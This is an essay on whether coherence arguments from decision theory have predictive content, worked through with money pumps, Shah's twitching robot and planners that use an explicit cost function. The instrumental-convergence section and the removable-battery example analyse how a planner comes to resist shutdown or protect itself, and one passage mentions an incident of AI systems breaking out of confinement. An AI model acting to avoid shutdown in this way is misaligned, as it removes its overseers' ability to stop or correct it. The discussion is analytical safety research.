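# Explicit cost functions and the charge that coherence arguments are empty

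## Coherence arguments, the vacuity objection and planners with a written cost

Coherence arguments, which are based on decision theory and common in writing on AI safety, are arguments that a capable agent will act as if it maximizes expected utility. An agent whose choices fit no single ranking can lose things it values and get nothing in return. A capable agent would presumably stop doing that, so its choices should come to fit one ranking. Critics reply that this conclusion is empty, because any behavior fits some ranking. Most of this dispute concerns agents that an observer describes from outside. Some machines, though, contain a cost function that an engineer wrote and compute it whenever they act, so the objection needs to be reconsidered for them.

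### Expected utility and its axioms

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky works through an example with fruit in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. A stranger offers to take one apple and flip a fair coin, paying one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The offer is worth

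$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2+\tfrac{1}{2}\times(3\times 0.5)=1.75,$$

against 1 for keeping the apple, so an expected-utility maximizer trades. Here either side of the coin beats the apple. If tails paid a single plum, the offer would be worth 1.25, and the probabilities would start to matter: with less than a one-in-three chance of heads, the trade would be a bad one.

Why should an agent's preferences come with numbers at all? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in the 1940s. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms. Completeness requires that for any two lotteries the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N. Under continuity, if M ranks strictly between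 L and N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture is worse. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the result, preferences that satisfy all four come with a function $u$ on the set of outcomes $\Omega$ such that

$$L\succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega\in\Omega}L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

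The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. This coherence theorem gives conditions under which such a representation exists, but it does not specify what counts as an outcome. Levine's example of a set of outcomes is the set of complete trajectories, each a record of everything that happens from start to finish.

### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't mention loss or exploitation. The connection comes from a separate kind of argument, the money pump. Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to get pineapple instead. The diner then accepts a free trade of the pineapple for onion, and another of the onion for mushroom. The diner now has the original mushroom slice and one penny less. Refusing every trade would have been strictly better, so the diner has followed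 what decision theorists call a dominated strategy.

A diner who knows all the offers in advance escapes this pump. Onion will lead back to mushroom, so the diner takes the pineapple and stops. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a pump that works despite foresight. In pizza terms, the first offer is to pay a penny, keep the mushroom slice and end the bargaining. A diner who refuses gets an offer of onion, and one who refuses that gets an offer of pineapple. The diner reasons backward from the last offer, where they would take pineapple over mushroom. The middle offer is therefore a choice between onion and pineapple, and the diner would take onion. That makes the first offer a choice between onion and mushroom minus a penny, so the diner pays, even though refusing all three offers would have kept the slice for free.

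In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky builds a money pump for violations of independence from the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in human choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 90% chance of nothing mixed into each, so anyone with both preferences violates independence. Suppose a switch selects between the gambles in the second pair. Someone with both preferences pays a penny to move it from the $1 million gamble to the $5 million one. A ten-sided die then determines whether the 90% chance of nothing has come up. If it has not, the person now faces the first pair and pays a second penny to move the switch back.

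Completeness is harder to defend in this way. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Since it does not, it has a gap in its preferences, and no expected-utility function represents them. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that such an agent need not lose anything, because it can follow the rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can reason backward from them, the rule protects it from every money pump for completeness and never forces it to act against a preference. Gustafsson rejects rules of this sort because he holds that only the options an agent can still reach should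 affect what it chooses now. That principle may be right about rationality, but it is a weaker guide to machines, since an engineer could build one that remembers what it refused.

### Yudkowsky's claim and the charge of vacuity

Yudkowsky argues that optimization strong and general enough to produce a very advanced agent should also remove the coherence violations that are easy to detect. His example is a traveler with circular preferences who pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 more to San Jose and another $50 back to Berkeley. An agent that behaved this way might notice the wasted $150 and change its behavior, or its programmers might notice. A training process might also penalize the behavior without anyone thinking about rationality.

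Yudkowsky's conclusion is deliberately about how coherent an agent appears to humans, because perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has. He claims only that humans will be unable to predict a specific, sizable violation in advance, since the agent could eliminate any violation simple enough for us to foresee. He allows for exceptions, such as a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware and cannot modify itself. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes the effect as a pressure of unknown strength. It makes an agent more coherent only if the agent can detect its inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it to matter, and can change its own preferences.

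The vacuity objection is that every behavior maximizes some utility function, if the function can be defined over complete histories of what the agent observed and did. Knowing that an agent maximizes a utility function therefore doesn't help predict what it will do. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection against Yudkowsky in 2018, showing how to construct such a function even for a robot that only twitches. Richard Ngo judged Shah broadly correct in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

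The charge can be put as a lack of predictive content, since "maximizes some utility function over histories" rules out no behavior in advance. Philosophers had met the same difficulty in the money pumps. The diner can protest that a mushroom slice one could have had for free is a different outcome from simply a mushroom slice. Gustafsson observes that if every such detail may distinguish outcomes, no sequence of choices violates any coherence requirement. His remedy is to count two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This restores the content but requires a substantive assumption about what an agent may reasonably care about.

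In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues against Shah that the pressure toward coherence still matters for agents that begin with ordinary preferences. Her example is a creature that inconsistently treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones. As it makes its preferences consistent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue purchases. This seems plausible, and it leads to predictions, but they depend on the assumption about the creature's initial preferences, since coherence alone would also permit wanting the exact sequence.

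### The planner

In all these arguments, an observer infers the utility function from behavior. Yudkowsky is explicit about this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A hospital administrator who saves as many lives as possible on a fixed budget must act as if a life had one consistent price. Suppose he accepts every option under $500,000 per life and rejects every option over $600,000, and no options fall in between. Then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well, and he may never have thought of a price. The ambiguity grows when the observer must also infer beliefs because, as Levine notes, many pairings of a goal with a model of the world fit the same behavior. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call expected-utility analyses "only weakly informative about AI behavior" and list analysis of an AI system's mechanism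 among the alternatives.

A planner with an explicit cost function is an agent for which that kind of analysis is easy. It chooses actions $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$ to solve

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}c(s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $f$ is the world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The cost $c$ assigns a number to each predicted state, low for good ones, and $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The planner starts from the current state, runs candidate action sequences through $f$, adds up the costs of each and picks the sequence with the lowest total. If the model gives probabilities instead of a single prediction, the planner minimizes the expected total.

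A planner that minimizes expected total cost is maximizing expected utility, with utility equal to minus the total cost. At the moment of choice, its ranking of predicted futures is complete and transitive because it ranks them by a single number, so no money-pump argument is needed to establish this. It is still uncertain how much behavior the description excludes, which depends on which parts of the utility function are fixed and which are free.

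An explicit cost function has a domain, which is the set of things it assigns numbers to, such as world states at single moments or whole histories. It also has a form, such as a sum in which every step counts equally, and the actual numbers it assigns.

In a toy example, we can count the plans that each assumption rules out. A robot starts on cell 0 of a corridor with numbered cells, and at each of two steps it can move left, stay or move right, which gives nine possible plans. If we know only that the robot maximizes some utility function over its action histories, all nine remain possible. If we also fix the function's domain and form, the robot minimizes some unknown cost $c$ on cells, summed over the cells it occupies after each step. Moving right and then back left has cost $c(1)+c(0)$. This is halfway between the cost of staying put, $2c(0)$, and the cost of moving right and stopping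 there, $2c(1)$, so it can never be the only plan with the lowest cost. The same reasoning rules out moving left and then right, and the two plans that wait one step before moving. Leaving ties aside, five plans remain, even though the robot's goal is still unspecified. If we then define the cost as the distance from cell 2, moving right twice has cost 1 and every other plan has cost at least 2, so only one plan remains.

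So a written cost function can have more or less predictive content, or none. If the cost is zero everywhere, all nine plans tie. Even a demanding cost function yields predictions only together with the world model and the search. Levine gives the example of a pizza-delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone's goal is harmless, but it sets the pizza down in traffic. Someone who knew its goal but not its map would have predicted the wrong behavior.

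### Instrumental convergence

Much of the interest in coherence arguments comes from the conclusions people have hoped or feared would follow from them. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. These include drives to self-improve and to turn vague goals into a utility function. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) illustrates the drive toward a utility function with a machine that must play both chess and checkers and so needs a way to weigh one against the other. Omohundro also argued that most highly capable systems would try to keep themselves running, preserve their current goals and gather resources. In 2012, Nick Bostrom refined the idea into the thesis now known as instrumental convergence,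 which holds that agents with many different final goals will tend to favor the same means, because those means help with almost any goal.

The standard illustration, a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips, is already a planner. It predicts fewer paperclips in a future where someone has destroyed it, so it favors plans in which it survives, without any separate instinct for survival. In the terms of the formula, a planner favors staying on when its model can represent being off, when the states it predicts after a shutdown cost more than the alternatives, and when its horizon is long enough to include those states. The corridor robot fails the first condition. Its model contains cells and moves but no switched-off state, so its cost function gives it no reason to resist being switched off. Similar conditions apply to gathering resources. For example,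 a planner that looks two steps ahead gains nothing from a stockpile that only becomes useful at the tenth step.

Whether an agent will guard its off switch thus depends on details that the phrase "expected-utility maximizer" leaves out. A twitching robot, a chess engine and a robot arm that plans toward a goal image can all be called expected-utility maximizers. But they differ in what their utility or cost function assigns numbers to, which behaviors that rules out in advance, and whether staying on, gaining resources or keeping options open follows from it.

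## A twitching robot that maximizes a utility function over histories

The twitching robot keeps jerking its motors whatever happens around it. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah 2018) uses it and two other agents to distinguish expected-utility maximization from having a goal in the ordinary sense. One of the others always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A. The other follows a randomly generated policy that assigns an action to every possible history. Shah argues that all three maximize expected utility and that there is no particular way to exploit any of them.

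### The construction

Suppose we know the robot's entire policy, meaning the action $\pi(h)$ that it would take after each possible history $h$. Shah's utility function is

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the robot acts for $T$ steps and we add up the utility from each step. Each step contributes at most 1, so no policy can total more than $T$. The robot's own policy $\pi$ gets 1 at every step, however the world responds, so it always totals $T$. Its expected total is therefore the highest possible in every environment, and any policy with some chance of departing from it has a lower expected total. The proof uses no facts about $\pi$, so it applies to any policy, including one that plays championship chess and one that only twitches.

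A robot that twitches three times, left or right each time, has eight possible sequences. If it twitches left, right, left, it scores 3 on the function built from its own policy, while three lefts would score 2. Three lefts score 3 on the function built from the policy of a robot that always twitches left. Each of the eight sequences scores highest on some function, as each of the nine plans did in the corridor.

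The proof has a gap if the robot's actions affect how long it keeps running, as a co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out in the comments under Shah's post. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch at all of ten steps, but someone will take out its battery after the second step unless it spends that step rolling away. If it twitches, it scores 2. If it rolls away, it scores 1 for the first step, 0 for the second and 8 for the rest, a total of 9, so always twitching is no longer optimal for the function built from that policy. We can fix this by giving the robot 0 at every step after it first departs from its policy. Rolling away then scores 1, and twitching still scores 2. In general, a robot that first departs at step $k$ totals $k-1$, while keeping to the policy would have scored at least $k$. Shah replied that he had been assuming a robot that runs forever, for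 which either version works.

Shah argues that this does not make the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem empty, because most of its axioms concern lotteries. An observer who watches a robot in a world without chance never sees it choose between lotteries, so the only remaining requirement is that the robot's ranking of outcomes be transitive. The observer can satisfy that by ranking whatever history the robot chose above the ones it passed up. In a later comment, Shah described the theorem as a way to compress a description of choices. With $N$ outcomes there are infinitely many lotteries, but $N$ numbers are enough to recover every choice between them. This shortens the description a lot when the outcomes are three kinds of fruit. But a robot with two actions and a hundred steps has about $10^{30}$ action sequences, and the theorem allows any number to be assigned to each.

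The repaired function does not imply that the robot will try to stay on or gather resources. Its policy is already optimal, so a spare battery would not increase its utility. One commenter objected that a constantly twitching robot could still be a threat if it were trying to ensure its future twitching, since a breakdown would prevent that. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent maximizing its amount of twitching would be dangerous, but he had in mind something like a random number generator hooked up to motors. If that machine breaks down at noon, the observer assigns utility 1 to the history in which it does.

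### Fine individuation

The philosopher John Broome gave an earlier example similar to the diner who distinguished two kinds of mushroom slice. In his example, from the early 1990s, a man named Maurice would choose Rome over mountaineering, staying home over Rome, and mountaineering over staying home. These preferences look circular. Maurice explains that mountaineering frightens him and sightseeing bores him, but that staying home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering. Staying home after turning down mountaineering is therefore a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome, and with four outcomes instead of three, his preferences are no longer circular.

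Describing outcomes this finely is called fine individuation. Broome would allow a distinction between outcomes only where it could justify a preference, and Gustafsson applies essentially the same principle to money pumps. In his 1996 paper *Rational Preference*, James Dreier concluded that fine individuation "threatens to trivialize the axioms". Maurice's behavior can't show whether he really distinguishes the two ways of staying home. No one can offer him a choice between staying home having turned down Rome and staying home having turned down the Alps, because what he turned down is part of each outcome. Repeating an ordinary choice doesn't help either, since the second occasion comes at a different time and may differ in other ways that matter to him.

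Dreier's solution is to ask the agent which distinctions he draws. If Maurice says he doesn't distinguish staying home after turning down one option from staying home after turning down another, then staying home is one outcome for him and his preferences are inconsistent after all. This works reasonably well for people, though it concedes that behavior alone cannot show that anyone's preferences are inconsistent. It does not work for a twitching robot, which cannot answer. A planner with an explicit cost function is a better test case than either, because we can look at what the function takes as input. If the input is a predicted state, and the state contains no record of the options the planner turned down, then the planner assigns staying home the same cost in both cases, even if an observer would count them as different outcomes.

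### Shah's exemption for explicit utility functions

Shah argues that we cannot infer that an agent has goals just because it can be modeled as an expected-utility maximizer. But he would expect an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. He reasons that such a function must be relatively simple, and that simple utility functions seem particularly likely to lead to goal-directed behavior.

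The first step is plausible as a point about storage. A table with an entry for every history of the hundred-step robot would need more than $10^{30}$ entries, so a function that fits inside a machine has to be far shorter than the table. But a much shorter function can still be complicated in the ordinary sense, and some designs, such as the architecture proposed by AI researcher Yann LeCun, learn part of their cost function from data.

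The second step is weaker, as the robot with the removable battery shows. Suppose an engineer writes a utility function that counts the steps at which the robot twitches, and gives it to a planner that looks ten steps ahead and can foresee the loss of the battery. Rolling away yields 9 twitches and staying yields 2, so the robot rolls away. The function counts only twitches, yet it leads the robot to protect itself. Now suppose the function instead counts the twitches before the first step at which the robot doesn't twitch. Rolling away then scores 1 and staying scores 2, so the robot keeps twitching and loses its battery. Both functions are explicit and about equally simple, but only the first makes the robot act to stay on.

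Shah said "most of the time", so one exception doesn't refute him. But the example suggests that simplicity is a proxy for what the function counts and how it adds up over time. It also shows how much changes when a machine actually computes its utility function. The gap in Shah's proof only made an observer's description wrong and in need of repair, but it makes a robot that plans with the function roll away.

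### Counterfactual behavior

In a later discussion, Shah conceded that expected-utility maximization is not vacuous if one specifies an agent's counterfactual behavior, meaning what it would do in situations it never encounters. But $U$ already covers histories that never occur, so knowing more of the policy just lets an observer fill in more of $U$. Counterfactuals add content only once we have also decided what counts as the same outcome.

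Suppose a machine always presses the left of two buttons, and so always gets an apple and never a banana. If we swap the fruit and the machine switches to the right button, we have evidence that it prefers apples. If it keeps pressing left, no strict preference between apples and bananas fits both observations, but a preference for pressing left does. So the swap can rule out a utility function over fruit but can't rule out utility functions in general.

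Shah's critic in that discussion argued that coherence theorems should yield falsifiable predictions about *E. coli*, because it swims in search of food and has limited resources. Shah agreed that the theorems have content in such cases, where it is often easy to see what counts as a resource. He was objecting to the more abstract argument that starts from the premise that a system is intelligent and concludes that it is dangerous. That objection still holds, because calling a system intelligent doesn't tell us what it treats as a resource or an outcome.

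Shah had defended this gap between intelligence and goals in the original post. An agent might know how the world will evolve and how to change it, but never act on that knowledge. One could even find the part of the agent that makes accurate predictions and see that it has no effect on the agent's actions. Shah "wholeheartedly" agreed that no one would build such an agent, but that is a fact about what people would build and doesn't follow from any theorem about rational choice.

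### Preferences inside the agent

Grace agrees that an observer can always find a utility function that the twitches of her example creature, Alex, maximize. But Alex may also have actual preferences and beliefs that do not favor those twitches. If Alex can notice the conflict and correct it, it will, and the twitching will change. On Grace's view, coherence arguments constrain behavior together with the preferences behind it, so behavior that looks coherent from outside may still be unstable.

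She compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy where they are. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually, once the couple settle their argument.

Her more practical example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for evening access it could have had for $5, and it can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say that the program preferred exactly this sequence of deals. But if it actually prefers more money and better memberships, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to change.

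Grace also objects that Shah's argument is about logical implication when it should be about probability. Coherence is informative if it makes some behaviors more likely than others, even if it rules none out. She thinks few processes of reform would end with an agent devoted to a convoluted series of twitches. But she acknowledges that it is less clear whether coherence arguments apply to a creature with nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

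In the comments under Grace's essay, Ngo argued that she had not said what the internal preferences are. In a footnote, she suggests that something might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This again defines preferences by behavior, so Shah's objection applies. Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about why it is good to have more of them. Real people also die if they take enough damage. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not learn much about livers, and Ngo thinks that people who reason about designing AI systems in terms of utilities are making a similar mistake.

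Shah replied that Grace had assumed what he was questioning. He thought her argument worked for agents that care about fairly simple things, but he doubted that one could infer from an agent's intelligence that it cares about anything. Their views ended up fairly close. Grace suggested that coherence pressure turns agents with weak goals into agents with strong ones, but that it probably disappears for things with no goals. In its summary, AI Impacts likewise expects pressure toward goal-directedness only "given some minimal initial level" of it.

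Ngo's complaint is hard to answer for an animal or a large neural network, where nobody can point to the part that is the preference. It is much easier to answer for a planner, because the cost function is a piece of code with an input and an output. We can specify it without watching the machine do anything, and we can change only the cost function and see how the plans change. An account of what this machine prefers may have other faults, but it doesn't have to rely on behavior.

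### Whether training removes odd preferences

The dispute came up again under Shah's post in 2026, this time about reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score. A defender of the original argument complained that Shah had missed how it works. The defender argued that in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes, strategies that pay to go around in circles, as in a money pump, will get worse grades, and training will remove them. In the same way, the defender said, most animals behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but the defender expected training to "crush out" such preferences.

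The same commenter cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face as a practical case, arguing that AI systems with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to break out of their confinement. People dispute how much one incident can show about general theory, and Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticizes how people have applied instrumental convergence to the attack. The attack is at most evidence about what training produces, and it doesn't show that a coherence theorem would have predicted the result.

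A second commenter replied that the argument needs both a premise that outcomes are what matter to the agent, which has to be justified, and the claim that a highly competent agent of this kind will show worrying instrumental convergence. On this reading, Shah's point is only that one can't leave out the premise. An agent might want to reject all planning and act at random from moment to moment, and it could satisfy that desire perfectly without ever gathering resources. The commenter considered training on outcomes a good reason to accept the premise, and expected future powerful systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But the commenter did not think that anyone had a proof of this, and saw an opening for people who want to build AI systems that care about other things as well.

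The reply is correct about the logic. The defender's case excludes the twitcher only by assuming an environment that grades later outcomes. If the environment graded each twitch and ignored its effects, the same training would produce a robot that twitches very well. Training can penalize a circular trade when the agent makes one and the score suffers, but it can't distinguish between two agents with different preferences if they behave identically in every situation that comes up in training. The defender's prediction is probably still a good one for systems that developers train to get results, but it is a prediction about training, and one can make it without a coherence theorem.

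### What a written cost replaces

The second commenter left open why outcomes matter to the agent. In a planner, they matter because an engineer wrote a cost function over predicted states and made the machine choose the plan with the lowest total cost. Nobody has to infer this from the machine's behavior or capability. The expected-utility description is true of the planner because it describes the computation the machine was built to do, as when we say that a calculator adds.

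This means that the description no longer rests on a coherence theorem. For example, the corridor robot's cost is its distance from cell 2, and it moves right twice if it starts on cell 0. If we put it on cell 4 instead, we can work out from the written cost that it will move left twice, because that plan has a total cost of 1 and every other plan has a total cost of at least 2. An observer who had only seen the robot move right could build a version of Shah's $U$ that fits everything so far, but would have to see what the robot did on cell 4 before filling in the next values. Our prediction uses the cost, the model and the search, but not the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

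The vacuity objection therefore doesn't apply to the planner, but the planner doesn't help defend coherence arguments against it. Those arguments are supposed to predict what capable agents will become, whoever builds them and however they work. A machine that ranks its options by a single number because an engineer programmed it to is no evidence for that prediction, just as a calculator is no evidence that capable machines tend to pick up arithmetic. The theorem still has a more modest use as advice to the engineer. If the engineer had written a rule that compares plans in pairs and sometimes ranks them in a circle, the theorem would be a good reason to rewrite it.

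A machine can also have an explicit utility function without outcomes mattering to it. An engineer could write Shah's $U$ into a machine, with the twitching policy stored as a short rule, and have the machine compute it at every step. We could predict the machine's twitches by reading the rule, but the premise that outcomes matter to it would still be false. Another machine could contain a well-designed cost function over world states and never use it, like Shah's agent whose accurate predictions have no effect on what it does. The premise holds only when the cost function applies to the predicted results of actions and determines which action the machine takes.

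Even then, "results" is a broad term. Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* distinguishes preferences over states from preferences over whole trajectories, and an engineer can write a cost function for either. Shah thought that utility functions over snapshots of the world make expected-utility theory more interesting, but that they can't capture everything we care about, and he saw no reason to assume that an AI system would have one. With a planner, we can check whether it has one by looking at its cost function. If the cost depends only on the state at the end of the plan, for instance, the planner is indifferent between any two routes that end in the same state.

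## A planner scored only on the state it ends in

Ngo illustrates the difference between states and trajectories with a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to get back to San Francisco. The example resembles Yudkowsky's taxi passenger. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes an older version, Omohundro's warning that someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will "waste a lot of money on taxi rides". Whether Ngo's traveler has made a mistake depends on whether the traveler's utility function assigns numbers to states or to trajectories.

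### Two readings of the same trip

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* starts from a mismatch between the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Yudkowsky's claim. The theorem concerns an agent's preferences at one moment, over outcomes of which only one will happen, while the claim concerns what an agent does over time. To connect them, we have to decide what counts as an outcome when an agent makes many choices in a row.

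Suppose they are world states. An agent is then coherent if we can give every state $s$ a fixed number $u(s)$ such that the agent always moves to the next state with the highest value $V$, where

$$V_t(s)=u(s)+\max_{s'}V_{t+1}(s')$$

and $s'$ ranges over the states it can reach in one step. This is a Bellman equation, the standard way to relate the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. If the traveler has three moves and may also stay put, the circle collects $u$ for San Jose, Berkeley and San Francisco. Going straight to the best of the three cities and staying there collects three times the highest $u$. The circle can match that only if the traveler values all three cities equally, and in that case the $150 in fares is a reason to stay at home.

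Now suppose that outcomes are whole trajectories. The traveler may simply rank trajectories that include a round trip above those that don't, and $150 is the price of the tour. By Shah's construction, some such ranking exists for any series of choices. Since Yudkowsky offers circular travel as an example of incoherence, Ngo infers that he must have states in mind. But no coherence theorem requires utility to be over states, and Ngo knew of no compelling argument that advanced agents will have utility functions of that kind. (Ngo later added a note expressing doubt that these two definitions are useful, while standing by the broad thrust of the essay.)

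### Ngo's three problems with states

Even if utility is over states, no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. People sometimes choose to change what they care about, and blackmail or brain damage can also change it. A traveler whose tastes changed on every leg could go around in a circle without ever acting against a current preference. Ngo doesn't press this problem, because the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more it stands to lose if its wants change. One reader objected that an agent that foresees such a change could also bargain with its later self and pursue a merged goal, which would be better than the two working against each other.

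Ngo considers it more important that some reasonable goals aren't about states. An author might want to write a book that is read at least once a year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't contain enough information to settle whether the author has succeeded, since the records of earlier years may be lost or forged. Shah suggested the example of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo thinks that almost everyone cares about trajectories to some extent, for instance when they care about following a moral rule.

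The remaining problem is that no state recurs exactly. The traveler who gets back to San Francisco is slightly older and remembers the trip. The traveler is therefore in a new state, and the three choices no longer form a circle, just as Maurice's preferences stopped being circular once there were two ways of staying home. We usually ignore such details, but an agent can care about them a great deal without violating any coherence theorem.

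Ngo concludes that coherence over states has content only once we sort states by the features humans consider important, and that the standard arguments no longer apply then. He would rather drop formal coherence as a predictor of behavior and use Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. This goes a bit too far, because even if the choice of features is subjective, there is a theorem about what follows once they are chosen.

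### A theorem about final states

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) consider a world in which the current state and action completely determine the next state. The agent has no memory apart from the state, and its policy picks an action for each state at each time. The process ends at time $T$, and only the final state has value.

If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal. The theorem shows that some policies are optimal only in this trivial case. These are exactly the policies whose choices contain enough inconsistencies to tie all the final states together.

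The proof works backward from the end. The value of a state at time $T-1$ is the value of the best final state it can reach, the value of a state at $T-2$ is the value of the best state it can reach at $T-1$, and so on:

$$V(s,t)=\max_{s'\text{ reachable from }s}V(s',t+1).$$

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest $V$. Suppose two different states at the same time step can each lead to either A or B, and the policy goes to A from one and to B from the other. If both choices are optimal, A and B must have equal values, because each is worth at least as much as the other. Each is also worth exactly as much as the final state the policy reaches from it, so those two final states must have equal values too. If a chain of such equalities links every final state, they all have the same value, and only the trivial assignment is left.

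If the chain does not include every final state, the equalities sort the final states into two or more groups. Whenever the policy chose a state in one group over a state in another, we rank the chosen group higher. These rankings can't form a cycle, because a cycle would have merged the groups. We can therefore number the groups from lowest to highest, and the policy is optimal for those numbers.

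The theorem holds in both directions, so if a policy passes Wentworth and Lorell's test, no further argument from its choices could show that it lacks a goal over final states. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) makes the same point about using representation theorems to evaluate language models. When the axioms are necessary and sufficient, a model that satisfies them cannot fail any further rationality test on the same data.

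### The three cities

Ignoring fares for now, the traveler can end the last leg in any of the three cities, including the current one. The policy always moves on, from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley and from Berkeley to San Francisco. It picks San Jose when all three cities are available, so for that choice to be optimal, San Jose must be at least as good a final city as the other two. The same reasoning applies to Berkeley and San Francisco, so all three have equal final value and the policy optimizes nothing.

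A policy for the last leg assigns a destination to each of the three starting cities, so there are $3^3=27$ possible policies. The theorem excludes the six that send the three cities to three different destinations. Two of these go around the circle, in opposite directions. Three swap a pair of cities and stay put in the third. The sixth always stays put, and Wentworth and Lorell use this kind of policy as their example. Staying put wastes nothing, but the theorem excludes it because a traveler who would stay in whichever city they happened to be in has no favorite place to end up. The proof doesn't involve money pumps or anyone trying to exploit the traveler, which Wentworth and Lorell count as an advantage over the usual arguments.

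The other 21 policies survive, though most are optimal only if at least two cities are equally good. For example, going to San Jose from San Francisco and to Berkeley from anywhere else is optimal if San Jose and Berkeley are equally good and San Francisco is worse. An earlier essay by Wentworth, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, works through a similar circle of a cookie, a carrot and a pizza, and considers a stricter rule under which an agent has to choose at random between equally good options. Under that rule, a policy that never randomizes can't depend on ties, so only three of the 27 survive: always going to San Francisco, always going to San Jose, and always going to Berkeley.

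*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), from a project that Ngo mentored, treats coherence as a matter of degree, not pass or fail. It defines a policy's coherence by how likely the policy is to result from a randomly drawn reward function. If we apply this idea by drawing a random value for ending in each of the three cities, ties practically never occur, so each of the three policies that always head for one city has a one-in-three chance of resulting, and the other 24 have practically none.

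### One trip is not a policy

The theorem rules out the traveler's policy but not the trip in Ngo's story. Someone who cares only about ending up in San Francisco can go anywhere on the first two legs, because San Francisco is still reachable on the third. If staying put counts as a leg, 27 three-leg routes start in San Francisco. Nine of them end there, including the circle, and a planner scored only on the final city is indifferent among all nine.

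The traveler's three choices also happen at different times, while the proof compares choices made at the same time. To show that the traveler is incoherent, we would have to know where they would have gone from San Francisco or San Jose at the time of the last leg, when they were in neither city. As with the machine that always pressed the left button, we need counterfactuals, and we also have to decide what counts as the same outcome.

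We could instead include money in the state. If the traveler starts with $150, the circle ends in San Francisco with nothing, while staying put ends in San Francisco with $150. Suppose that ending in San Francisco is better than ending anywhere else, and that more money is better in any given city. Then staying put throughout is the only optimal route of the 27. But without the assumption about money, being broke in San Francisco could be the best final state. An engineer who writes a cost function has to decide in advance how to value money. If the cost function ignores it, saving money improves the planner's score only when the money pays for later legs.

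### Rewards along the way

The theorem requires that the agent receive no reward before the end. Suppose the traveler gets 2 points for every move to the next city on the circle, and 1 point for ending in San Francisco. Starting from San Francisco, three moves around the circle score 7. Starting from San Jose or Berkeley, they score 6 and end where they started. The best alternative from either city gives up one of the circle moves to end in San Francisco, and scores 5. Always moving to the next city is therefore optimal from every city, even though the final cities are not equally valuable.

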